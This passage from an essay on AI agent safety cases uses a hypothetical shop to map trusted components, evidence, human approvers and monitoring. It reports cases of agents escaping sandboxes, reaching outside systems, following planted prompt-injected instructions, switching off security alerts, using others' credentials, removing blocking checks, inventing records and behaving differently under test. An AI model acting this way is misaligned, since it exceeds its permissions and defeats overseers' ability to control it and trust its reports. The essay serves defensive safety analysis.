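The third step is necessary because some components back each other up. Suppose either of two separate checks would stop a large refund. The claim still holds if one check fails, so the second step keeps neither, but the claim fails if both checks fail. The second step finds exactly the components that belong to every possible base, since a component can be left out of some base only if the others are enough without it. Either of the two checks can complete the base, and the safety case should state which one it relies on.

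### First claim: large refunds need a person

The shop claims that no refund above €200 is paid without a person's decision. "Refund" here means a single call to the payment system.

| Component | Suppose that | Can the claim fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent's model | it requests €5,000 and invents an approval | No, the payment system refuses |
| Notes store | it gives the agent false notes | No, for the same reason |
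| Payment system's check | it pays without a valid approval | Yes |
| Payment credential | it also allows payouts that skip the check | Yes, if the agent can use it outside the refund tool |
| Approval screen | it shows €30 when the request is for €300 | Yes |
| Supervisor | she lets a script approve everything in her name | Yes |
| Build pipeline | it installs a payment system without the check | Yes, while it has the deployment key |

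The model is outside the base only if the agent has no other path to the ledger, where the shop records payments. It may have one now. If code under test can read the deployment key, the coding agent could install a version of the payment system without the limit, and the refund agent could ask it to. Both models would then be in the base for a claim that seems unrelated to them. Taking the key out of the pipeline would remove them if a developer also reviews every change to the payment system before it goes live, though the developer would then be in the base.

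The trusted base depends on the wording of the claim as well as the design. The current claim requires the supervisor to make a decision, but not necessarily a good one. If the shop claimed that no customer receives more than €200 without being owed it, the base would also include the supervisor's judgement and the order records she consults. If the shop applied the €200 limit to each order instead of each call, the base would also include the model, because only its instructions stop it from splitting a €400 refund into two calls.

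### Second claim: customer data stays inside

The shop also claims that the agent emails no customer data to outsiders, meaning anyone except the shop's staff and the customer concerned. The email tool sends any text to any address, and nothing checks the destination. If the model emails a customer's complaint to a stranger, the claim is false, so the model is part of the trusted base. The harness is also part of it because it could pass the wrong customer's ticket to the model, and so is the ticket system because it supplies the reply address.

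The assumption about the model has to hold whatever a ticket contains. A weaker assumption, that the model behaves well when tickets are honest, would put everyone who can write a ticket into the base, and the shop has no grounds for trusting all of them. (Whether any model deserves the stronger assumption is a question of evidence.)

Checking destinations would help, but it would not remove the model from the base. If a program let the agent write only to the address on the order, the model could still paste one customer's complaint into a reply to another. To remove the model, the program would also have to write the text itself, filling in a fixed template from the order to which the address belongs. The base would then consist of that program, the templates, the order records and everyone who can change an address in them, including the supervisor, whom a ticket might persuade to do so.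 As with the file transfer, shrinking the base would limit what the agent can do, since it could no longer answer an unusual question in its own words.

### Writing the assumptions down

Each component in a base gives rise to a trust assumption, a statement about that component that the argument relies on but does not prove. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts assumptions in the part of a safety case that sets out its scope, alongside the description of the system. These assumptions include conditions such as how people will use the system, how long the case remains valid and how well the safeguards work. The last condition needs care because a case that simply assumes its safeguards are effective may have assumed most of what a reader wanted it to show.

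A safety argument should also record which claim uses which assumption. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, places the main claim at the top of a diagram and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. An assumption appears as an oval marked "A", attached to the claim that needs it. *Combining software evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, explains that a structured notation lets developers see why they need each item of evidence and lets reviewers judge whether the whole set is sufficient. If the shop changes its approval screen, the diagram shows that someone has to re-examine the refund claim but not the email claim.

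An assumption also needs an owner. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that nobody fully understands systems of this kind, so organisations should state their assumptions, make the supporting evidence open to inspection, assign responsibility for each, and track what would invalidate it. He points out that a colleague who signs off a change can face questions and sanctions, whereas an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation arranges it. The owner should therefore be a person. One entry for the refund claim might read:

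- **Assumption:** the refund agent's payment credential cannot make payouts.
- **Used by:** the claim that large refunds need a person's decision.
- **Owner:** the finance manager.
- **No longer holds if:** someone replaces the credential or widens its permissions.

"The payment system is secure" would be a much worse entry, because no single test or event could show that it had stopped being true.

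### Guards that share a component

Safety cases often claim layered defence, meaning that if one guard fails, another will stop the harm. That claim doesn't hold if the guards depend on the same component. Suppose each of two guards misses one bad request in 100. If they fail independently, both miss about one bad request in 10,000. But suppose they also rely on a shared component that fails on one request in 1,000, disabling both guards. About 11 bad requests in 10,000 then get past both. A third guard that relied on the same component would reduce this only to about ten.

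To look for components that every guard depends on, the reviewer can write out each guard's trusted base as if the others didn't exist, then see which components appear in every list. For example, the shop might have a €200 check, a daily ceiling and an automatic alert to the finance manager. If all three run inside the payment system, one faulty update could disable them all at once.

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a design called PunkGo that concentrates several guards in one program, the kernel. The kernel records agents' actions, enforces limits on what they may change, counts each action against a budget and holds some actions for a person's approval. A serious fault in the kernel could therefore defeat all four guards. Concentration can still be sensible, because one small program is easier to verify than four, and Anderson recommended centralising security functions for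 similar reasons. But the safety case should then count the kernel as one layer and require correspondingly strong evidence for it. Zhang calls the kernel "verified" but lists machine-checked verification as future work.

A guard can also share an input with the agent it checks. For example, a company might have a second model examine the agent's requests before they run. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a learned filter has the same weakness as the agent if it reads the same mixture of instructions and untrusted text. They accept that such filters can reduce the number of successful attacks. But the company shouldn't multiply the two models' failure rates as if they were independent.

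### Trusted bases in recent agent designs

Zhang excludes the language model from the trusted base, as do Bhattarai and Vu. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) also excludes it, and considers agents whose information may go out of date while they reason. For example, an agent might check a supplier's certificate and then place an order just after someone revokes the certificate.

| | Zhang | Bhattarai and Vu | He and Yu |
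|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Agents stay within their limits and cannot alter the record of their actions | No output from the model can cause a forbidden action | An action takes effect only if its inputs still hold, or a rule accepts their current values |
| Trusted | The kernel, the hardware and the hash function | The policy checker, the adapters that run approved actions and the component that verifies where text came from | The mediators that record inputs, the registries of rules, the issuers of approvals and their keys |
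| Stated limits | An attacker with full control of the operating system | Harm done through permitted actions | Inputs that bypass the mediators, and dependencies missing from the rules |

Zhang's exclusion matters because the owner of a personal computer usually has full control of its operating system, and could stop the kernel and rebuild the log with different contents. PunkGo may therefore support the claim that an agent cannot alter the log, but an insurer relying on the log would also have to trust the owner. The budget has a smaller gap, because whoever submits an action reports how many bytes it output. Running a command deducts 25 units plus one for every 256 bytes of output. Unless something else checks the reported number, an agent that produced 25,600 bytes and reported none would lose 25 units instead of 125.

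In Bhattarai and Vu's design, the model proposes an action from a fixed list, a checker that contains no language model allows or denies it, and an adapter turns an allowed action into a tool call. Their theorem states that if the checker is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a denied action. The premises already contain most of that conclusion, so the theorem is mainly useful as a list of what to verify. It also does little to support the shop's second claim if the policy allows the agent to send email without further conditions. The design can label text as confidential and block it from leaving, but the agent would then need an exception to discuss a customer's own complaint with her. Whoever wrote that exception would be part of the trusted base.

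He and Yu's mediators record everything the model reads during a task, and a digital seal protects the record from alteration. But the seal doesn't make the recorded information true. If a customer falsely reports a lost parcel in a ticket, the mediator will accurately record the false report. A claim that the shop refunds only genuine losses would still depend on customers' honesty or on a separate check with the courier.

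All three designs also depend on whoever writes the rules, although none lists that person among its trusted components. A checker enforces a mistaken rule as reliably as a correct one, and such mistakes are easy to make. In an example from He and Yu, an order is valid only if its size plus the existing exposure stays within a cap. They write that, under a cap of 100, an order of 60 may remain valid if exposure rises to 45. The total would be 105, so a rule written to match that sentence would let the system approve orders above the cap.

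Every design also depends on layers that its users are unlikely to inspect, such as the processor and the compiler that turned its source code into a running program. Dykstra cites Ken Thompson's demonstration, four decades ago, that an attacker can plant unexpected behaviour at the point where inspection stops. Anderson had already asked for compilers free of hidden "trap doors", or for independent checks of their output, and wanted people with security clearances to write the security functions. A shop can't do much of this. It can list these layers once, as assumptions behind all its claims, and focus on the components it controls. Those include the settings page where someone can change the refund limit from €200 to €20,000, and everyone who has a password to that page.

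## What evidence each trusted component needs

The reviewer has to choose evidence that suits each trusted component, because some can be inspected more thoroughly than others. For the page where the shop sets its refund limit, an engineer can read the code and list everyone who can log in. Nobody can inspect the model that writes the shop's emails as thoroughly.

| Component | Example at the shop | Main evidence | What stays open |
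|---|---|---|---|
| Small deterministic code | The €200 check | A proof, or a test of every input | Whether the rule itself is right |
| Sandbox or network | The build machine | Configuration checks and attempts to break out | Routes that nobody tried |
| Classifier | A filter that looks for customer data in outgoing email | Measured rates of misses and false alarms | Emails unlike the test examples |
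| Human approver | The supervisor | Her decisions on planted bad requests | How she decides under pressure |
| Outside supplier | The hosting company | Contract, audit, attestation, restore drill | Whatever the audit left out |

Deterministic code always gives the same output for the same input, so one test of each input is enough. If the payment system stores an amount in cents as a 32-bit number, it has about 4.3 billion possible values. Testing each one with and without a valid approval takes 8.6 billion runs of the check, or less than two and a half hours at a million runs a second. The test would include negative amounts, which a person choosing examples might forget. It would not cover every forged approval or two requests that arrive together, so an engineer would have to check those cases by reasoning about the code.

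For a sandbox or network, a configuration check compares the actual settings with the intended ones, and an adversarial test runs a program inside that tries to get out. The shop needs both, because the intended settings can themselves leave a way out. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that on 20 September 2026, a model OpenAI was training got limited internet access through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. An escape proves that a hole exists, but how much can be learned from a failed attempt depends on the attacker's skill and persistence.

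The evidence for a classifier needs to include two error rates, because its two kinds of mistake have different consequences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a classifier that reads a tool's description and labels what the tool can do, such as send, spend or delete. If it labels a dangerous tool as harmless, the tool may bypass the user's rules, whereas labeling a harmless tool as dangerous usually causes an unnecessary prompt. On 100 new tools, many of them chosen to be difficult, its main label matched the human raters' for 90 tools and its full set of labels matched for 69. Yan did not test it on descriptions written to mislead it, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform if a supplier were dishonest.

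Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 10,000 of the refund agent's emails contains another customer's data, and the shop's filter misses 1% of these leaks and stops 1% of harmless emails. For every leak it catches, it will stop about 100 harmless emails, and someone has to review them all.

For an outside supplier, the shop usually has to rely on documents. A contract gives the hosting company a reason to restore a deleted database and may compensate the shop if it fails, but compensation doesn't recover the records. An audit helps if its scope matches the assumption. In SOC 2, a common audit for service companies, a Type 1 report covers whether controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. Both types can exclude the supplier's own suppliers and may depend on controls that customers have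 to operate themselves. Technical attestation, in which a chip signs a fingerprint of the software a machine has loaded, is narrower still, because it lets the shop confirm the software's version but not its quality. If the safety case assumes that the hosting company can restore the database within four hours, the best evidence is a drill in which it does so.

### What clean tests can support

Suppose a component fails on a proportion p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same mix that the component will meet in use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

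(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore still be 1%. If one of the 300 tests fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The tests have to be independent. If 300 test tickets reword the same ten attacks, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and ten tests with no failures give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate.

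The calculation doesn't hold when an adversary chooses the inputs, because it bounds an average over the tester's mix of inputs. If one wording in a billion deceives the refund agent, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every ticket. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 95%.

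Adversarial testing supports a different kind of statement, such as "three specialists who knew the design spent two weeks trying to get customer data out and failed". This gives no failure rate and covers only attackers with similar skill, knowledge and patience, but it is much more relevant to the claim about customer data than results from 300 ordinary tickets.

### Scaling the evidence to the consequence

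Engineers have long used graded levels to decide how much evidence a component needs. IEC 61508, a standard for industrial electronic safety systems, bases the required reliability of a guard on the harm it has to prevent. The table below gives the standard's safety integrity levels for a guard that has to act no more than once a year. The last column, which is not part of the standard, applies the 3/n rule to the upper limit of each range.

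| Level | Average chance of failing when needed | Clean independent tests for the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Suppose a harmful proposal reaches the shop's pipeline once a year, and the shop would accept losing its database once in 2,000 years. The guard can fail on at most one in 2,000 harmful proposals, which puts it at level 3. At higher levels, the standard recommends stricter methods for developing software and expects the people who assess the system to be more independent.

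Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, has seven evaluation assurance levels. At level 1, evaluators mainly test the product's functions. By level 4, they also examine its design and source code, and level 7 requires a formal mathematical description of the design. The level describes how thoroughly evaluators examined the product's claims, so a buyer also has to read the claims. For example, Windows 2000 earned level 4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed its users were not hostile.

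AI developers also set safeguard requirements by level. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

A small shop doesn't need a certificate, but it can apply the same principle. A monthly sample of the log may be enough for refunds below €200. The check on larger refunds should get the exhaustive test and a second engineer's review. For the database, the shop should look for evidence that doesn't depend on a failure rate.

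### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) is about software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, that might be allowed only one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that one system meets this limit would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli argue that using several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem, because nobody could run enough tests to show that the programs fail independently.

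Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) reaches a similar limit with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate and sees the program run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). A year without failure therefore gives only an even chance of another. Other evidence, such as good development practice or the record of similar products, can raise that confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini find that it cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

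Testing the refund agent runs into this limit at a much less demanding target. At 1,000 tickets a day, the agent handles 3.65 million tickets in ten years. To show that its model causes a harmful proposal less than once in that time, a tester would need about 11 million independent tests with no harmful proposals, and the result still wouldn't cover attackers. If the shop takes the deployment key out of the pipeline, it can rule out the route through an unmerged proposal without estimating that rate.

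### What a proof leaves to trust

A proof can cover every input, including those an attacker would choose. The best-known example in operating systems is seL4, a microkernel (the small core that controls which programs may use which memory and devices). In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what a formal specification allows, and a computer program checked every step. The proof took about 20 person-years. Testing and everyday use had already revealed 16 defects, and work on the proof revealed another 144.

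The proof moves trust from the C code to a set of assumptions, which the project publishes:

- The compiler translates the C code faithfully. (Later work checked the compiled program directly for some processors, which removes this assumption there.)
- The kernel's assembly code, about 600 lines in the 2009 version, is correct.
- The hardware follows its specification, and nobody has tampered with it.
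- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations correctly.
- The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
- For the later proof of confidentiality, no information leaks through side channels outside the model, such as the timing of operations.

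A user also relies on the program that checked the proof and on the specification, which may allow something the user doesn't want. For example, if the shop ran its pipeline on seL4 and gave code under test the right to read the deployment key, the kernel would correctly let that code read it. Each of these trusted components needs its own evidence, most of it weaker than a proof.

Separate proofs for each component don't automatically amount to a proof for the whole system. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots and other physical systems, warns that components that are each reliable or verified can still form an untrustworthy system if their assumptions or interfaces are incompatible.

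### Guards that miss the same requests

Two guards can fail together because they share a component, as in the shop's payment system, or because some requests are hard for both. Let p be each guard's miss rate and β the fraction of its misses that it shares with the other guard. Both then miss about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

of the bad requests. With p = 1% and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.1% and the second 0.0081%, so about 0.11% get past both guards, compared with 0.01% if they failed independently. The first term also means that making each guard ten times better, with β unchanged, reduces the total only about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

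Components built by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

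The shop could measure the overlap by sending the same bad requests to both guards. Suppose the first misses ten of 1,000, and the second misses one of those ten. The estimated overlap is 10%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. Without a much larger test, the shop should rely only modestly on the second guard.

### How reliable approvers are

Several recent studies measured how well people catch bad requests from agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to her auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's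 contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
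| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

When people had more information, they made fewer bad approvals but also refused slightly more harmless requests. The evidence that the arrangement of the facts matters is weaker. After adjustment, the last screen reduced bad approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

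In the earlier example of the value of waiting, acting at once was worth 4 and waiting for a perfect approver was worth 8. Waiting is worth about 4.5 with the error rates of the plainest screen and about 5.5 with those of the best screen.

Real approvers may miss a larger share of bad requests, because bad requests are rarer at work than in this study. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search simulated baggage images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Searching images is a different task from reading approval requests, but a supervisor who has seen 200 legitimate requests in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

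In Yan's main experiment, setting rules in advance didn't stop people from approving actions that went beyond the task. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of them excessive in this way. Participants who approved every action separately let through about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 46% when a model reviewed actions automatically and 60% when participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of consequence. Participants in this last group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in that group, participants had approved 133 when the actions came up.

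Approvers can also be confident and wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without visible signs of failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, and many ran only generic checks that could not have revealed them. Other approvers don't review each action, or don't have enough information to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent approve its own actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script does.

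The shop can measure how often its supervisor approves bad requests by occasionally planting some among the real ones, with her general agreement but without telling her which they are. The payment system must stop a planted refund even if she approves it. If she refuses all 20 planted requests, her miss rate could still be about 14%, and the result covers only the kinds of deception the tester thought of. The shop should also count the good requests she refuses, since an approver who refuses everything would otherwise pass.

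### The model as a trusted component

The claim that the refund agent emails no customer data to outsiders depends on an assumption about its model, so the reviewer needs evidence for that assumption. Asking the model what it would do isn't enough. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screens. For each harmful task, it compared the agent's action with the model's answer when shown the same screen and asked whether to stop or proceed. In five configurations, agents took the harmful step in 16% to 68% of the runs where the model had answered that it should stop.

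The answers were still informative, because the harmful step was more common (75% to 95%) where the model had said to proceed. The models answered "stop" on 62% to 97% of the harmful tasks, so a separate call that reviews each action might prevent some harm. Before relying on such a call, a company would need to know how often it would stop harmless work.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways to gather evidence about alignment, which the company defines as whether a model behaves as intended. The simplest is a fixed set of test tasks built around known failures, such as bypassing a denial or exceeding permissions. These tests can show whether a new model does worse than earlier ones on problems the developer already worries about. However, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI was surprised to find that models which often reasoned about what a test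 was checking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

Monitoring real work gives evidence about situations that no test designer imagined. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too. But monitors can miss misconduct, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. OpenAI also points out that when safeguards block an action, they hide how the model would have behaved without them.

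OpenAI uses other agents to search for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. These auditing agents change the task and adapt to the model's responses. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can disprove the assumption that a model never does something. If the search finds nothing, how strongly it supports that assumption depends on how thoroughly the agents looked, as with any adversarial test.

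This evidence could support a limited claim. For example, it could show that misdirected emails are rare on tickets like last month's, or that one model resists a known set of attacks better than another. It would not justify assuming that the refund agent's model leaks nothing, whatever a ticket contains. The limited claims are enough only for losses the shop could bear.

### OpenAI's two posts on safety cases and risk

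OpenAI depends on assumptions about its models even while it is training them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, on hold, partly to "establish more evidence of alignment". The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

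OpenAI's guidelines cover the model, the sandbox and the monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists measures such as checking training tasks for ways to earn rewards by cheating, tracking whether models recognise tests, repeatedly attacking the sandbox, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review the safety case, each with the right to veto the run, and that the managers who lead the training would answer for the case in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company.

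The November post on managing risk covers all of these stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment". Once staff and customers use the model for real work, it needs wider access, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system. As the sandbox restricts the model less, the safety argument depends more on the model's behaviour, so the evidence about the model has to be strongest when it has the most access.

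The response times of some guards can be measured. IT之家's report on the November post describes a control that can stop a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. Responses this fast would help against an attack that lasts days, like the one on Hugging Face, but would come too late to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

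In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the September guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if a guard stopped it. This is a sensible rule for evidence in general, because a blocked attempt supports the assumption that the guard works but undermines the assumption that the model won't attempt misconduct.

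### The dispute over frontier safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by the safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), makes a more basic criticism. It points out that researchers justify safety cases for advanced AI by the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification works only if the researchers also adopt the methods behind the record, and the paper argues that they mostly haven't.

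Feakins and colleagues object mainly to when AI safety cases are written. In established practice, engineers start the safety case with the design and maintain it until the system goes out of use. Much of the work on AI instead starts with a finished model and relies largely on tests to judge whether it is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers reduced the danger throughout development, not just because the engines passed test flights. Engineers use the term "paper safety" for what results when a case is written only to confirm a decision. The paper also criticises a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an argument to connect them.

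The criticism about timing applies more to some of this work than to the rest. Buhl and colleagues propose that developers justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and they define development to include design and training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the Buhl paper discusses the whole life of a system, but only briefly. OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet the objection because they call for documentation before training continues. But they are open to another of the criticisms, that separate cases for separate stages can miss how decisions at one stage affect the next.

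An engineer can explain why a thicker engine blade survives a bird strike, but nobody can yet explain with similar confidence how a change in training will affect what a model does with an unfamiliar ticket. The safety argument for the model therefore has to rely more on tests. That lack of knowledge is a much weaker excuse for the sandbox, the credentials and the approval process, because people design these and can argue about them in the traditional way.

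The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (effects on how people form beliefs) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, according to Feakins and colleagues. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to documents written at the end.

At the shop, both sides would have reason to distrust a report that 300 test tickets led to no deletions. A better report would record that the reviewer found the route to the database, the shop removed the key from the pipeline because of it, and a test proposal then failed to read the key.

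## How a map becomes wrong, and how to test it

When a test proposal fails to read the deployment key, the shop learns about its pipeline on the day of the test. What it wants to know is whether the agent can do only a limited amount of harm from now on. A map supports that conclusion through three premises:

1. The map lists every path to a serious effect.
2. A guard on each path holds.
3. The shop can repair whatever passes the guards.

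The conclusion must also limit the total loss, because many small repairable mistakes can add up to more than the shop can afford. If the guards let through at most r euros of damage a day, and the shop takes T days to notice and stop the agent, the loss is at most rT. With a ceiling of €2,000 a day on refunds and three days to notice and stop the agent, the loss is at most €6,000. For effects that nobody can repair, such as disclosing a complaint, the third premise is false, and the argument depends on the other two.

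### Paths nobody listed

The first premise is the hardest to defend because it covers paths the reviewer hasn't thought of. The reach calculation uses only the edges someone has drawn on the map, and no general algorithm can find every way a changing system might pass on an access right.

The main reply is to deny connections by default. The shop puts a boundary around the build machine that refuses every connection not on a short list. The reviewer then only has to claim that all traffic passes through the boundary and that the boundary enforces the list, rather than that the map lists every path out of the machine. If the shop has 40 systems, there are 1,560 possible connections from one to another. If it permits 60 of them, the reviewer needs to examine only those 60 and the boundary.

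The same rule works for actions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, tested a trading agent that was allowed to order certain shares. The software blocked an order for options, which were outside the permitted scope. It also blocked an invented action, trading a "structured derivative", that was not on any list of forbidden actions.

Denying connections by default still leaves some paths open. A permitted connection can carry more than its purpose requires. For example, an email tool that is allowed to write to customers could send one customer another's complaint. The boundary itself can also have flaws. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI redesigned its research networks so that taking over one workload or supporting service does not give an attacker access to the internet. An escape should then require two failures,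 provided the two barriers don't share a component. Network settings don't control the supervisor who reads the agent's messages, so the reviewer still has to list the paths that run through people.

### Guards that were not there

A guard can fail to protect a path without anyone defeating it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The classifiers could have passed every test on the company's other traffic during that time. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. It covered the training runs and internal uses the company considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools.

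It helps to put the guard next to the effect instead of at each entrance. Suppose five routes lead to the payment system, and each route's guard has a 1% chance of being absent or wrongly set up. If those chances are independent, there is about a 5% chance that at least one route is open. A single guard inside the payment system reduces that chance to 1%, and it also covers a sixth route that nobody listed. OpenAI likewise advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

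Three disclosures in 2026 described agents that reached outside systems during testing or research, and each contradicted a different assumption. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, summarised in Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, the assumption was that a test environment would keep its agents off the internet. In the three incidents described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it was that another company's test environment had no internet connection. In the Australian government's disclosure about a Medicare statistics portal, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it was that an agent looking up public information would stop when a website refused its request.

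These assumptions need different evidence. A check of the settings could have found Anthropic's open connection before the tests began, but testing OpenAI's barrier also required trying to break out of it. The Australian case involved an assumption about the model's behaviour. A website owner can't rely on that assumption at all, because visitors' agents may run on any model and the owner usually won't know which.

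### Damage discovered late

A company can repair damage only after someone notices it. The Australian portal was accessed on 18 June, and the government heard of it 84 days later, on 10 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it. US Rep. Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the company's incidents went undetected for roughly three months. India's computer emergency team described further cases in October, and Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that none of the affected organisations had detected the access themselves.

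These delays may be longer than usual, because a victim who notices an intrusion at once doesn't need an AI developer to reveal it. But they show how much the bound depends on T. If the shop took 84 days to notice mistaken refunds, its bound would rise from €6,000 to €168,000, and any undo window measured in hours would have closed long before then.

An incident discovered late can still do little harm. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The agent could reach little on the portal that anyone could misuse, which limited the harm even though detection didn't.

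Keeping records doesn't make T short unless someone reviews them. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so the evidence was already there. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Continuous monitoring costs money, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A safety case that relies on repair should therefore state who is looking for each effect and how soon they will notice it.

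### How a correct map goes out of date

A map can be wrong from the start because the reviewer missed something, such as a token in a forgotten file, which is what the PocketOS agent found. Even a perfect map can become wrong after the reviewer has finished.

A tool can change after the shop has approved it. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a read-only connector that gains a write action or a new destination in an update. It advises companies to block the new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it. The shop can have a program compare each tool's definition with the approved copy and stop the tool if they differ. This catches a new action or argument, but not a change to the code on the supplier's server that leaves the definition the same, so the shop also needs to limit what the tool's credential can do.

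New combinations can be dangerous even if every part stays the same. Suppose the shop lets the coding agent fetch web pages to read technical manuals. The reviewer checks the new tool, finds that it only reads, and approves it. But the coding agent also reads the shared notes, which contain customers' complaints, and a web request can carry text in its address. Complaints can now leave the company this way, and neither tool's inventory entry lists the route.

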